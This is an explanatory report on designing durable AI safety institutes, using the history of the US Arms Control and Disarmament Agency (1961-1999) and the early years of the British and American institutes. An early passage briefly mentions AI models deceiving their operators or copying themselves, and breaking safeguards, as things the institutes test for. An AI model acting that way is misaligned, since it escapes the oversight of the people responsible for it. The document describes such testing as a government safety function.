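# Designing AI safety institutes to last: lessons from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

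## What AI safety institutes and the arms control agency were created to do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and flaws. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. From 1961 to 1999, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) advised presidents on limiting weapons, prepared and ran negotiations with other governments, paid for research, and worked out how to check that countries were keeping their agreements. Congress then abolished it and gave its work to the State Department.

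AI safety institutes and ACDA have little subject matter in common. ACDA is worth studying for someone designing an institute today because it lasted nearly four decades, during which political interest in arms control rose and fell several times, while the oldest AI safety institutes are three years old.

### AI safety institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

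Their central activity is model evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do and how it fails. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the new institute would probably begin with four kinds of tests. It would check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it could harm society, for instance through biased output or manipulation. It would also try to break models' safeguards and look for abilities that might lead to people losing control of a system, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The department added that evaluations might not find the full limits of a model's abilities, that the institute would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions.

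The institutes need developers' help to test models before public release, and they have obtained it through voluntary agreements. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI covering access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards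 weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

The institutes also publish guidance and tools. In late 2026 NIST was asking for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting some task. The UK institute offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free to other researchers.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that none had regulatory powers. According to the paper, a small technical body that issues no binding rules can move quickly, recruit experts, and stay out of some political fights. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it belongs to a different category because it regulates the whole European market. The institutes differ considerably in size. Britain's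 AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

President Kennedy signed the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* on 26 September 1961, after the Senate had passed it by 73 votes to 14 and the House by 290 to 54. The act gave the new agency four functions: conducting research to support policy, preparing and managing American participation in negotiations, providing public information, and preparing for verification, meaning the inspection and control systems that a treaty might require.

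The agency's research remit included methods of detecting nuclear tests, the analysis of national budgets to estimate what other countries spent on weapons, the effect of disarmament on American industry, and better communications between governments to reduce the risk of accidental war. The remit gave the agency no power over the armed forces. Under the act, any step obliging the United States to disarm or limit its forces required a treaty or a further law.

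ACDA's influence therefore depended on advice, and the act made its director's advisory role slightly awkward. The director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the Secretary of State and the president, yet held primary responsibility for the subject "under the direction of the Secretary of State". ACDA's reporting line thus ran to two people, one of whom was the other's subordinate. The drafters also foresaw quarrels with the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. They allowed, but did not require, the president to set up a procedure for settling these quarrels and for bringing the director's view to the president when a major disagreement persisted.

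According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, ACDA usually had 200 to 300 staff, too few to carry out its four tasks in full, but it often led in each of them more than its size would suggest.

### Why compare them

Governments created ACDA and the AI safety institutes when worry about a technology was high. The Senate voted for ACDA a week after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. In her foreword to the UK institute's founding paper, the responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Such worry gets a body founded and funded, but the worry may not last.

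Both also depend on larger institutions with other goals. ACDA relied on the State Department for much of its administration and could borrow officers from the military. It also needed information from departments whose weapons it might propose to limit. The US institute is part of the Commerce Department, and the current task list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The British department wrote in 2023 that safer AI would enable wider adoption. Both aims are legitimate, but they mean that the people who control the institute's budget will sometimes want things that a bad test result would hinder.

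AI safety institutes also resemble ACDA in having no power to compel anyone. ACDA could recommend a treaty, and an institute can report that a model is dangerous, but others decide whether to act. Araujo and colleagues suggest that developers have another reason to cooperate with an institute, because governments might otherwise turn to stronger enforcement. If that is right, a fall in public concern would weaken the institutes by reducing political support for them and by making the threat of enforcement less believable.

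The institutes also differ greatly from ACDA. ACDA dealt with foreign states, and a negotiation, once begun, needs people to staff it. The institutes deal with private companies that release new models every few months and can decline to share them. ACDA's natural opponents were in the military, whereas an institute is more likely to meet resistance from industry and from ministers who want growth. ACDA's record is therefore useful for questions such as whom the head reports to and who pays the staff, but hardly at all for how to test a model. Because it is a single case, it can show ways an expert body weakens but not how often that happens.

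Writers on AI disagree about the value of nuclear analogies. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes one camp that finds them helpful for understanding strategic competition and another that thinks they distract from the new frameworks AI needs. Little published work appears to compare ACDA directly with the AI safety institutes, so the comparison here draws mainly on the record of each.

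### Durability and its four parts

A lull in concern is a period of years in which politicians and the public pay little attention to a risk. The risk may shrink, hold steady or grow during that time. If it has gone away, closing the institute is the right choice. The reason to design an institute to last is that attention may fall while the danger remains.

Such a body lasts if it keeps four things, each of which can be lost separately: its legal existence, its original function, its expert staff, and its ability to give unwelcome advice. Suppose a dam collapses, and the government sets up an independent Dam Safety Office, whose forty engineers inspect dams and report the dangerous ones to the prime minister. After fifteen years without another collapse, the government moves the office into the energy ministry, which asks it to help sell the country's turbines abroad, and inspections fall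 to a handful a year. Thirty-four of the engineers leave for better pay, and the ministry replaces them with trade specialists, so only six engineers could respond if a dam cracked. The director still writes an annual report on weak dams, but it now goes to the deputy minister for exports, who has no reason to pass it on. Despite these changes, the office still has its name and its founding law.

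The move into the ministry was absorption, which means turning an independent body into a unit of a larger department. The shift from inspections to sales was mission drift, a lasting change in a body's work away from its founding purpose. Drift takes care to diagnose because a body in a field like AI has to change its work to stay useful. The British department said at the outset that its institute would adjust its activities within its mission, and it put both safety and security in scope. A new emphasis on security alone is therefore weak evidence of drift. The evidence would be stronger if the institute had also stopped testing for something on the original list.

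A function can also outlive the body created to perform it, at least on paper. Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, still lists ACDA's four functions, in a different order and with nonproliferation (stopping the spread of weapons) added, but it now assigns them to the Secretary of State. The wording of the law does not show whether a secretary who also runs the rest of foreign policy gives them as much attention as a specialist director did.

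Some of the four parts are easier to observe than others. Anyone can look up whether a body exists, and an outsider with enough time can count its specialists and compare its published work with its founding tasks. Unwelcome advice is much harder to observe, since outsiders seldom learn of a warning that an official decided not to forward. The usable evidence of it is mostly indirect: whom the head reports to, whether the body can publish without permission, and what happened to people who brought bad news.

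### The legal terms

Executive creation means setting up a body by order or ministerial decision, without a law that establishes it. The US institute began this way. The Commerce Department announced it in the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) describes the institute's job as supporting the duties that the order gave the department. ACDA had a statutory basis, meaning a law that established it and stated its duties, and ending it took another act of Congress, in October 1998. Its forerunner, the US Disarmament Administration, had no such protection. It was a State Department unit dating from September 1960, and President Eisenhower never appointed a director for it. The 1961 act transferred its staff, records and money to ACDA.

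The 1961 act authorized up to $10 million for ACDA, to remain available until spent, but it did not provide the money. In the US Congress, an authorization is a law that permits a programme and suggests its funding, and a separate law, called an appropriation, provides the money. Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing.

A sunset clause ends a body's authority on a set date unless the legislature renews the law. The 1961 act had none, so ACDA could in principle continue indefinitely. The $10 million ceiling had a similar but milder effect, because an agency that has used up its authorization has to ask for another. Congress passed the next one in November 1963. Both kinds of renewal give a legislature a regular occasion to review a body's work, but they also allow opponents to let the body lapse by not acting.

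### The British forms

The British government has its own terms for how independent a body is from ministers, and the least independent form is a unit of a department. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* describes offices and taskforces as distinct groups inside a department, usually with a specific task or project to deliver. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce and describes itself as a research organisation within its parent department. It has no separate legal existence that a minister would have to undo.

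An executive agency is more separate from its department. The Cabinet Office's guidance page *Public bodies* defines it as a clearly designated unit that is administratively distinct from its department but legally still part of it. The Met Office, which forecasts the weather, is one. An executive agency has its own chief executive and produces its own accounts, but the department sets its policy, and the handbook describes its job as carrying out the department's functions rather than giving policy advice. That makes it an odd fit for an institute whose purpose includes giving ministers advice they may not want to hear.

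Two other forms have more separation from ministers. A non-departmental public body works at arm's length from ministers and usually has its own legal personality, so it can hold property and sign contracts in its own name. Ministers still set its strategic framework and normally appoint its chair. A non-ministerial department is a government department without its own minister, and it usually has its own estimate, the spending request that goes to Parliament. Either form may rest on an act of Parliament, as the Environment Agency (a non-departmental public body) and the Food Standards Agency (a non-ministerial department) do. "Statutory public body" is a convenient name for bodies like these, although it is not a Cabinet Office category. The British Council, also a non-departmental public body, rests on a royal charter instead.

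The Cabinet Office's handbook tells British government departments to treat new public bodies as effectively a last resort. Under its guidance, the form a body takes should depend mainly on how much freedom from ministerial control it needs to do its job. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says in its explainer *Public bodies* that the labels for these forms can be arbitrary. Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces, was already describing itself as an executive agency in its accounts by 2015, but the Cabinet Office didn't classify it as one until 2020, apparently without any major change in its finances, governance or work.

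## How the arms control agency lost influence and was abolished, 1961 to 1999

### The early years and the Nonproliferation Treaty

Large majorities in both houses voted for the 1961 act after members settled where to put the new agency. The Senate's bill put it inside the State Department, but the House's version, which kept it separate, became law. John McCloy, who argued for the bill on the administration's behalf, told senators in effect that arms control was too important to bury in the State Department.

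Thomas Graham, who spent much of his career at ACDA, explained the reasoning for a separate agency to a Senate subcommittee in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (2008). The State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and arms control often strains them. An official who presses Pakistan about its nuclear programme makes trouble for the colleague who looks after relations with Pakistan. Graham argued that when both work for the same department, the colleague usually wins. ACDA's director could take such a dispute to the president.

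In *ACDA*, Krepon quotes Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, warning Congress that the agency might turn into "a sort of bureau of beatniks". The founders reassured doubters by involving Republicans. William Foster, the first director, was a Republican who had been deputy defense secretary, and Lovett himself joined the agency's advisory committee.

ACDA's largest success was winning a policy dispute with the State Department. In the mid-1960s State was promoting a nuclear force that the United States would share with its NATO allies in Europe. ACDA wanted a treaty to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries, which was hard to reconcile with a shared force. By Graham's account, ACDA argued for the treaty almost alone within the government and then led the American side of the talks in Geneva. President Johnson pursued the treaty over the objections of major allies, and it became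 the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Most accounts of this dispute come from people who worked for the agency, so they may overstate how alone it was. They also agree that Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State at the time, had testified for the 1961 bill and supported ACDA's role, which suggests that independence alone does not explain the agency's success.

The agency was also well funded. Its budget rose every year until fiscal 1966, when it reached about $10 million, according to *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources At The Arms Control And Disarmament Agency* (1984), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Spending on outside research peaked the same year at about $6 million.

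### SALT I and the cuts of 1973

ACDA's formal position began to weaken in 1969, a year after the NPT, when it started to lose the chairs it held in interagency groups. The government worked out much of its arms control policy in these groups, where several departments tried to agree. According to GAO, ACDA led none of the principal groups through the 1970s.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and a temporary agreement limiting offensive missiles. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor at ACDA, led the American delegation for more than two years, while Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, bargained with Moscow without the delegation's knowledge. The journalist Luther Carter (1973) reported in *Arms Control Agency*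 that the White House left Smith out of the final negotiations in May 1972 and did not invite him to Moscow for the signing. ACDA had also given advice that Nixon and Kissinger disliked. Krepon recalls that it warned against missiles with several warheads and expressed doubts about nationwide missile defence.

Smith resigned in January 1973. The White House gave the next round, SALT II, to a career diplomat who had no post at ACDA, and then cut the agency's budget and staff. Luther Carter put the new budget at $6.6 million, down from $10 million, and contract research at $500,000, down from $2 million. The administration asked every member of the agency's outside advisory committee to resign. McCloy, the committee's chair, had been trying for weeks to see the president, according to a newspaper column that Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (*Arms Control*, 1973). The administration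 also forced out much of the senior staff, and the Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986) reported that a fifth of the employees lost their jobs. Foster told Luther Carter he thought the administration was trying to abolish the agency "by indirection."

The final cut seems to have been somewhat smaller than the one announced. GAO's figures show a budget of about $8 million in fiscal 1974 and 156 permanent posts, down from 189 five years earlier. Even so, the agency had less money for research and had lost its lead role in the main negotiation with the Soviet Union. Nixon's spokesman described it as "a research and staffing agency".

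None of this required a change in the law. In April 1973, in the middle of the cuts, Nixon sent Congress ACDA's annual report and called 1972 the most rewarding year in the agency's history, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. The cuts are better explained by distrust than by a loss of interest in arms control, since the Moscow agreements were less than a year old. Nixon thought the agency disloyal, according to the Monitor. The White House also consulted Senator Henry Jackson, an influential critic of SALT I, on Smith's replacement. Jackson believed that ACDA had a selfish bureaucratic interest in reaching agreements and should not run negotiations. His objection has some merit, because an agency that exists to produce treaties may undervalue the option of having none. But the changes also removed the official who had told the White House things it did not want to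 hear.

### Recovery, and the directors of the 1980s

The new director, Fred Iklé, was a defence scholar known as a sceptic, but by Graham's account he rebuilt much of the agency. Congress helped with a 1975 law that made the director the principal adviser on arms control to the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets senior ministers on defence and foreign policy. Congress also gave ACDA a part in reviewing weapons programmes and nuclear exports. Under President Jimmy Carter, Paul Warnke both ran the agency and led the SALT II talks, so ACDA regained the role Nixon had taken from it. By fiscal 1980 it had 199 permanent posts, and in fiscal 1981 its budget passed $18 million. But consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1966, so this bought less than its earlier $10 million budget. Krepon, who worked there in the Carter years, writes that the agency never felt independent.

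The next decline in staffing was steeper, and GAO counted 154 posts in fiscal 1983, the fewest since ACDA's first year of operation. The agency had no confirmed deputy director from January 1981 to June 1983, and for a total of eight months it had no confirmed director either. For much of 1983, about 30 percent of its top management posts were vacant or filled only by acting officials. ACDA closed its operations analysis office and gave up its largest computer. The assistant director in charge of verification told GAO's investigators that he had too few people to do all of his job. At the time of their fieldwork, ACDA belonged to more than 20 interagency groups but chaired none of them.

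Again, the agency declined while there was still arms control work to do. GAO noted that arms control activity was increasing, with two new sets of talks on nuclear missiles under way at once. Of ACDA's three periods of decline, only the last coincided with a lull in concern. In 1973 and the early 1980s, the danger came from administrations that cared about arms control but disagreed with the agency's approach.

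President Reagan's appointees included people who doubted the value of arms control treaties. Spurgeon Keeny, president of the Arms Control Association, a private group that promotes arms control, wrote in its *In Memoriam* (1997) that ACDA's leaders in those years were opponents of arms control as often as advocates. Smith told the Monitor in 1986 that "heretics" might be a better word for them than sceptics. Kenneth Adelman, then ACDA's director, replied that arms pacts do not guarantee peace. He said that SALT II had led the United States to slacken its defence effort while the Soviet Union pressed ahead, and that the administration had at least got Moscow to discuss real reductions. Adelman's position held up better than critics expected, because Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

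In the early 1980s, the government lost ACDA's distinct view on arms control. According to Krepon, the agency usually sided with the Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to make them. The Pentagon could make its case without help from a small agency. A director should still be free to tell the president that a particular treaty is bad.

Congress tried to restore ACDA's influence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called the agency's lack of chairmanships "unacceptable". A 1983 law required the director to attend NSC meetings on arms control and related subjects, including weapons procurement and the defence budget. For fiscal 1984 Congress authorized $20.9 million, about $4.5 million more than the administration had first requested, and ACDA became co-chair of two interagency groups. But GAO reported that ACDA officials and outside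 observers generally agreed that the agency's influence depended largely on the director's relationships with the president and the Secretary of State, which legislation could not guarantee.

ACDA regained money and posts faster than influence. By June 1990 it had 218 authorized positions, about 60 people on loan from the State and Defense Departments, and a budget of $33.4 million (GAO, 1990). Yet in *The State Department and Arms Control*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lind (1989) wrote that ACDA had become secondary to State. It worked in State's building, surrounded by larger offices with equal or greater expertise. Lind proposed enlarging ACDA by moving some of State's arms control work there, arguing that State was too eager for agreements with Moscow. Six years later, Heritage published a call for ACDA's abolition.

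### The Stimson review and the 1994 law

In December 1992, a month after Bill Clinton's election, a Washington research institute published a diagnosis, the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992). Krepon was one of its writers. It listed these signs of decline:

- The director had lost political standing, and the most influential arms control advisers of the Reagan and Bush years had worked at State.
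- Most arms control ambassadors now belonged to State, which was also taking over the coordination of support for negotiators.
- Experienced staff had left, often for other parts of the government, and ACDA found it harder and harder to fill its top jobs.
- Foreign governments with serious arms control business increasingly took it elsewhere.
- ACDA's capacity to pay for and carry out research had fallen markedly since the 1960s and 1970s.

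The review also said there would probably have been no Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the chemical weapons ban that countries were about to sign in Paris, without ACDA's prodding and technical knowledge. It called the agency's lawyers indispensable in drafting treaties. It warned against abolishing ACDA because other departments had weak records on stopping the spread of weapons and carrying out treaties, the two tasks it expected to matter most after the Cold War.

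Clinton's team took most of 1993 to decide whether to keep ACDA. It delayed naming a director in deference to the State Department, which wanted to absorb the agency. In June one senator introduced a bill to abolish ACDA, and within weeks the Senate had a rival bill to strengthen it. Both are listed in the Congressional Record's 1993 index entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. An internal review found less hostility to the agency than the delay suggested. Graham says that the civilian leadership of the Pentagon and the Energy Department backed a stronger, independent ACDA, that the CIA, the White House and the office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were benevolently neutral, and that only the State Department was opposed. Clinton kept the agency and chose John Holum, a lawyer and former Senate aide, to run it.

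Congress agreed. In April 1994 it passed the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Act as part of the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1994 and 1995* (1994). According to notes in the U.S. Code, the act's declared purposes were to strengthen ACDA and improve congressional oversight of its work and budget. The act also required the director to report on ACDA's "revitalization" by the end of 1995. The House voted to abolish the agency before that deadline.

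### The merger plan of 1995 and 1996

The proposal to merge ACDA into State began inside the administration. In late 1994 Secretary of State Warren Christopher proposed absorbing ACDA, the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran cultural exchanges and broadcasting abroad, and the Agency for International Development (AID), which handled foreign aid. Vice President Al Gore, who was running a programme to "reinvent" government, turned the idea down early in 1995, according to Government Executive's *Diplomatic Disorder* (1996). The Christian Science Monitor's *A Mega-State Department?* reports that the heads of the threatened agencies, above all Brian Atwood of AID, had lobbied hard against it.

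By then the Republicans had won both houses of Congress, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Helms took up the plan Gore had rejected. The fullest record of what followed is the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*. Helms announced a bill in March 1995 to eliminate all three agencies, and the House passed a similar one on 8 June. Senate Democrats blocked debate on Helms's bill until December, when he accepted a compromise that required $1.7 billion in savings but did not require abolishing any agency. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed that the president must abolish one agency of his choice. Most people assumed he would choose ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill in April 1996, partly because it interfered with his control of the executive branch, and the House could not override him.

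ACDA had survived the fight but lost staff. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, Stephen Ledogar, then ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva, said the best staff began to leave after the 1994 election because they saw no future. Few outsiders wanted the senior jobs because the Senate might never confirm them.

### From the White House message to 1 April 1999

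In December 1996, a month after Helms won another term, the White House told Holum that ACDA could no longer be a separate agency. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight. According to Graham, they all favoured negotiating, since Congress was hostile, nobody in the executive branch would defend the agency, and groups outside government showed limited interest. The resulting deal included safeguards, such as access to the president for the under secretary who would take over arms control. The next administration discarded most of them.

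The administration's most urgent foreign policy aim was Senate approval of the CWC, which would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Helms opposed the treaty and had kept it in his committee for months. On 17 April the Senate's leaders announced that they would hold a debate on it the following week. The next day the White House announced that the State Department would absorb ACDA and USIA, while AID would stay separate but answer to the Secretary of State. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April.

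Abolishing ACDA still required a law, which took another eighteen months. Both houses passed merger bills in June 1997, the Senate by 90 votes to 5, but unrelated disputes over abortion restrictions in overseas family planning and unpaid United Nations dues then delayed the legislation. In December 1997 Holum became acting under secretary at State while still running ACDA, so the merger had begun before Congress approved it. Congress eventually moved the provisions into a huge spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998. Keeny complained in the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* that the agency was ending "almost unnoticed". Staff had T-shirts printed with a sinking ocean liner marked ACDA and the caption "She went before her time". ACDA closed on 1 April 1999.

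The budgets in the table are not adjusted for inflation. The staff figures are not strictly comparable, because some are counts of authorized posts and others are counts of people.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | about $10 million | | GAO |
| 1969 | | 189 posts | GAO |
| 1974 | about $8 million | 156 posts | GAO |
| 1980 | | 199 posts | GAO |
| 1981 | over $18 million | | GAO |
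| 1983 | just under $16.4 million | 154 posts | GAO |
| 1990 | $33.4 million | 218 posts, plus about 60 on loan | GAO |
| 1999 | $41.5 million | about 250 people | Congressional Research Service |

### Why the White House gave ACDA up

Keeny says that abolishing ACDA was one of the concessions made to win Senate approval of the CWC. He was not a neutral witness, having lost his own job at ACDA in the 1973 purge, but there is good evidence for a bargain. Helms had said he would block the treaty unless the administration reorganized the foreign affairs agencies, according to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997), and the two announcements came a day apart. Officials called the timing a coincidence, and the Congressional Research Service found no explicit link between the issues. But Ledogar, Graham and Krepon all describe a trade, as does Dean Rust, who had worked at ACDA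 for some 25 years. Rust adds that the administration had been negotiating with Congress in secret for up to two months.

The CWC explains the timing of ACDA's abolition better than it explains why ACDA was the agency chosen. AID stayed separate, although Helms disliked it at least as much, and ACDA had been the agency expected to go under the bill Clinton vetoed a year earlier. Some administration officials also expected Congress to try again and wanted to propose their own plan first. ACDA might therefore have lost its independence even without the CWC, though perhaps later and on other terms.

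Holum gives more weight to vacant posts. The 1961 act allowed ACDA up to four assistant directors, each of whom needed the Senate's consent, and by early 1997 all four posts were vacant. Holum says in *Looking Back* that Helms, whose committee handled the nominations, "would simply sit on ACDA appointments". Holum negotiated the merger and so had reason to present it as forced, but Graham confirms the vacancies, and Ledogar's account of candidates staying away is consistent with them. The vacancies explain why ACDA's leaders chose not to fight the merger, but not why Helms wanted the agency abolished. The Senate was also not solely responsible for them. Keeny blamed the Clinton administration for delaying appointments in its first term, and GAO had found a similar pattern of vacancies under Reagan. Helms could more easily keep the agency short of leaders because both administrations had already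 let senior posts stay empty.

Efficiency was the official reason for the merger, but it is a weak explanation of why the president changed his mind. The White House's *Reinventing State, ACDA, USIA and AID* (1997) said the plan would end bureaucracies designed for the Cold War and streamline policymaking. State did want the merger well before anyone tied it to the CWC, and Keeny acknowledged that both Christopher and his successor, Madeleine Albright, were keen on it. But two years before the plan, Gore's staff had told Congress that merging the agencies was unwise and would save no money, according to Bruce Gregory, who worked for a commission that advised USIA. The official in charge of the merger said in Government Executive's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999) that it would not reduce the total number of jobs.

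These explanations are compatible. State supplied the plan, Helms applied the pressure, and ACDA was easy to give up because it had no senior team and few allies.

### The case for abolition, and the reply

People who wanted to close ACDA had serious arguments. Helms called the agency and its mission "Cold War relics". John Tierney, who had been a special assistant at ACDA for twelve years, argued the case at greater length in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1995), written for the Heritage Foundation. He argued that the Soviet Union was gone, that existing treaties would take decades to carry out, and that the remaining negotiations did not justify a separate agency, whose annual budget he put at $61.2 million. He also objected to the agency's purpose, because he saw arms control as one of several ways to protect a country and thought a government should not pay an agency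 to advocate it as the preferred one. On this view, Reagan got better treaties by building up American forces first.

Tierney could also cite State's inspector general, who concluded in December 1992 that ACDA had lost ground to other agencies. The inspector general had found no consensus among the hundreds of experts interviewed on what ACDA should do, or on whether a separate agency had any role. The Stimson Center, which wanted to save ACDA, agreed that arms control expertise had spread widely through the government, except in chemical disarmament, nuclear nonproliferation and multilateral diplomacy.

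Supporters of consolidation at State and in Congress cared more about coherence. They said that separate agencies sometimes pursued conflicting agendas, and that each kept its own press office, administrators and congressional liaison staff. They argued that a single department would give the president clearer advice and let the Secretary of State use aid, broadcasting and arms control together. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the congressional plan for all three agencies could save $3 billion over five years. Rust preferred an independent ACDA, but he told colleagues that human rights and drug control had no agencies of their own and asked why arms control should be different.

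The evidence against the charge of duplication is strong. At a briefing on the agency's last day, recorded in the USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999), Holum said that officials matching up jobs for the merger had found little overlap. ACDA negotiated agreements among many countries, while State pressed individual governments to comply with them. Holum added that ACDA had already cut its staff by 6 percent while its workload grew. He was defending his own people, but Rust also remembered very little overlap, and the decision to keep everyone's job suggests the same. Critics of the merger also questioned the promised efficiency, because State was itself notorious for poor management and for sending too many decisions to the secretary's desk.

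Events also contradicted the claim that the work was finished. ACDA led the effort that made the NPT permanent in 1995 and the negotiation of a treaty banning all nuclear tests the following year. The spread of weapons had replaced the Soviet arsenal as the main worry, and on this issue arms control conflicted most with ordinary diplomacy. Holum gave the example of Pakistan. American law required the president to certify certain facts about Pakistan's nuclear programme, and ACDA argued that he could no longer honestly do so. The State Department resisted to protect relations with Pakistan, but the first President Bush sided with ACDA.

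Tierney's complaint about advocacy is harder to dismiss. ACDA's defenders valued it as a counterweight to departments with their own biases, and never claimed it was impartial. Whether a president needs such a counterweight depends on how well the other departments present the case for restraint, and the Pakistan dispute suggests that the State Department would not always have done so. Tierney saw this difficulty too, and proposed two small independent commissions, one on verification and one on nonproliferation, to keep those judgements free from the pressures on executive agencies.

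### The order in which the parts failed

ACDA first lost its ability to give unwelcome advice. It began losing its interagency chairs in 1969, and by 1972 the White House was making the decisive bargains without the agency's director. ACDA kept its legal right to advise the president, and Congress reinforced that right in 1975 and 1983. The U.S. Government Manual (1998) still described the director as the president's principal adviser on arms control. In practice, the advice mattered when a president or secretary of state chose to listen, as Rusk and the first President Bush did.

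ACDA next lost its original function. Its research funding had been falling since 1966, and in 1973 it lost the lead in talks with the Soviet Union. It regained the lead under Warnke, but by 1992 most arms control negotiators worked for the State Department. ACDA kept a real role in treaties among many countries almost to the end.

The agency's third loss was its expert staff, although the first damage to the staff came in the same months of 1973. The agency rebuilt its staff numbers twice, but after 1994 experienced people left with little prospect of being replaced. Much of the expertise still survived the agency's abolition, because about 200 of its staff moved to the State Department.

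The last thing ACDA lost was its legal existence, which continued for 26 years after the Nixon cuts. Graham thought this legal survival mattered a great deal, because even a weakened agency had a structure that a determined director could revive, as Iklé did in the 1970s. That possibility ended when ACDA was abolished at midnight on 31 March 1999.

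## How the US and UK institutes were created, renamed and led, 2023 to 2026

ACDA kept the same name and founding law for 37 years but lost most of its influence during that time. The US institute has had three names in three years and has never had a founding law, but its staff still test AI models, and it has outlasted the presidential order that prompted its creation. The British institute has outlasted the department that first housed it.

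### The US institute under Biden

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required companies training the largest models to inform the Commerce Department and share the results of their safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. The order also required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating models and for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It did not mention an AI safety institute.

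The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The department put the institute inside NIST, which was already responsible for writing the guidelines the order required.

The institute had no director until February 2024, when Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, appointed Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House. In April Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people intend.

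The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI followed in August 2024. They led to joint tests by the American and British institutes of two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes published the results in November and December. Within about fourteen months of its announcement, the US institute was doing the work its founders had described.

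### How the institute outlived the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order directing officials to review all actions taken under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The institute was an obvious candidate for closure. Kelly left in early February. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. These weeks are the closest the institute has come so far to a lull in official concern.

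Biden's order prompted the institute's creation, but the institute survived the order's revocation because it did not legally depend on it. Revoking an order ends the instructions in it, but a unit that a department has set up inside a permanent agency remains until someone closes it. NIST has existed since 1901, and a law of January 2021 had already told it to research how to measure AI systems and to develop voluntary standards for them. The institute's staff worked for NIST, on tasks that NIST could lawfully carry out with or without the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their agreements with the institute, not with the White House. Ending any of this would have required a decision by the new Commerce Secretary, and he chose to keep the institute.

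The reporting duty for companies, the compulsory part of Biden's system for testing models, rested on the order alone and ended when the order was revoked. The voluntary part survived, probably in part because the institute asked little of companies and gave them something useful in return. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News.

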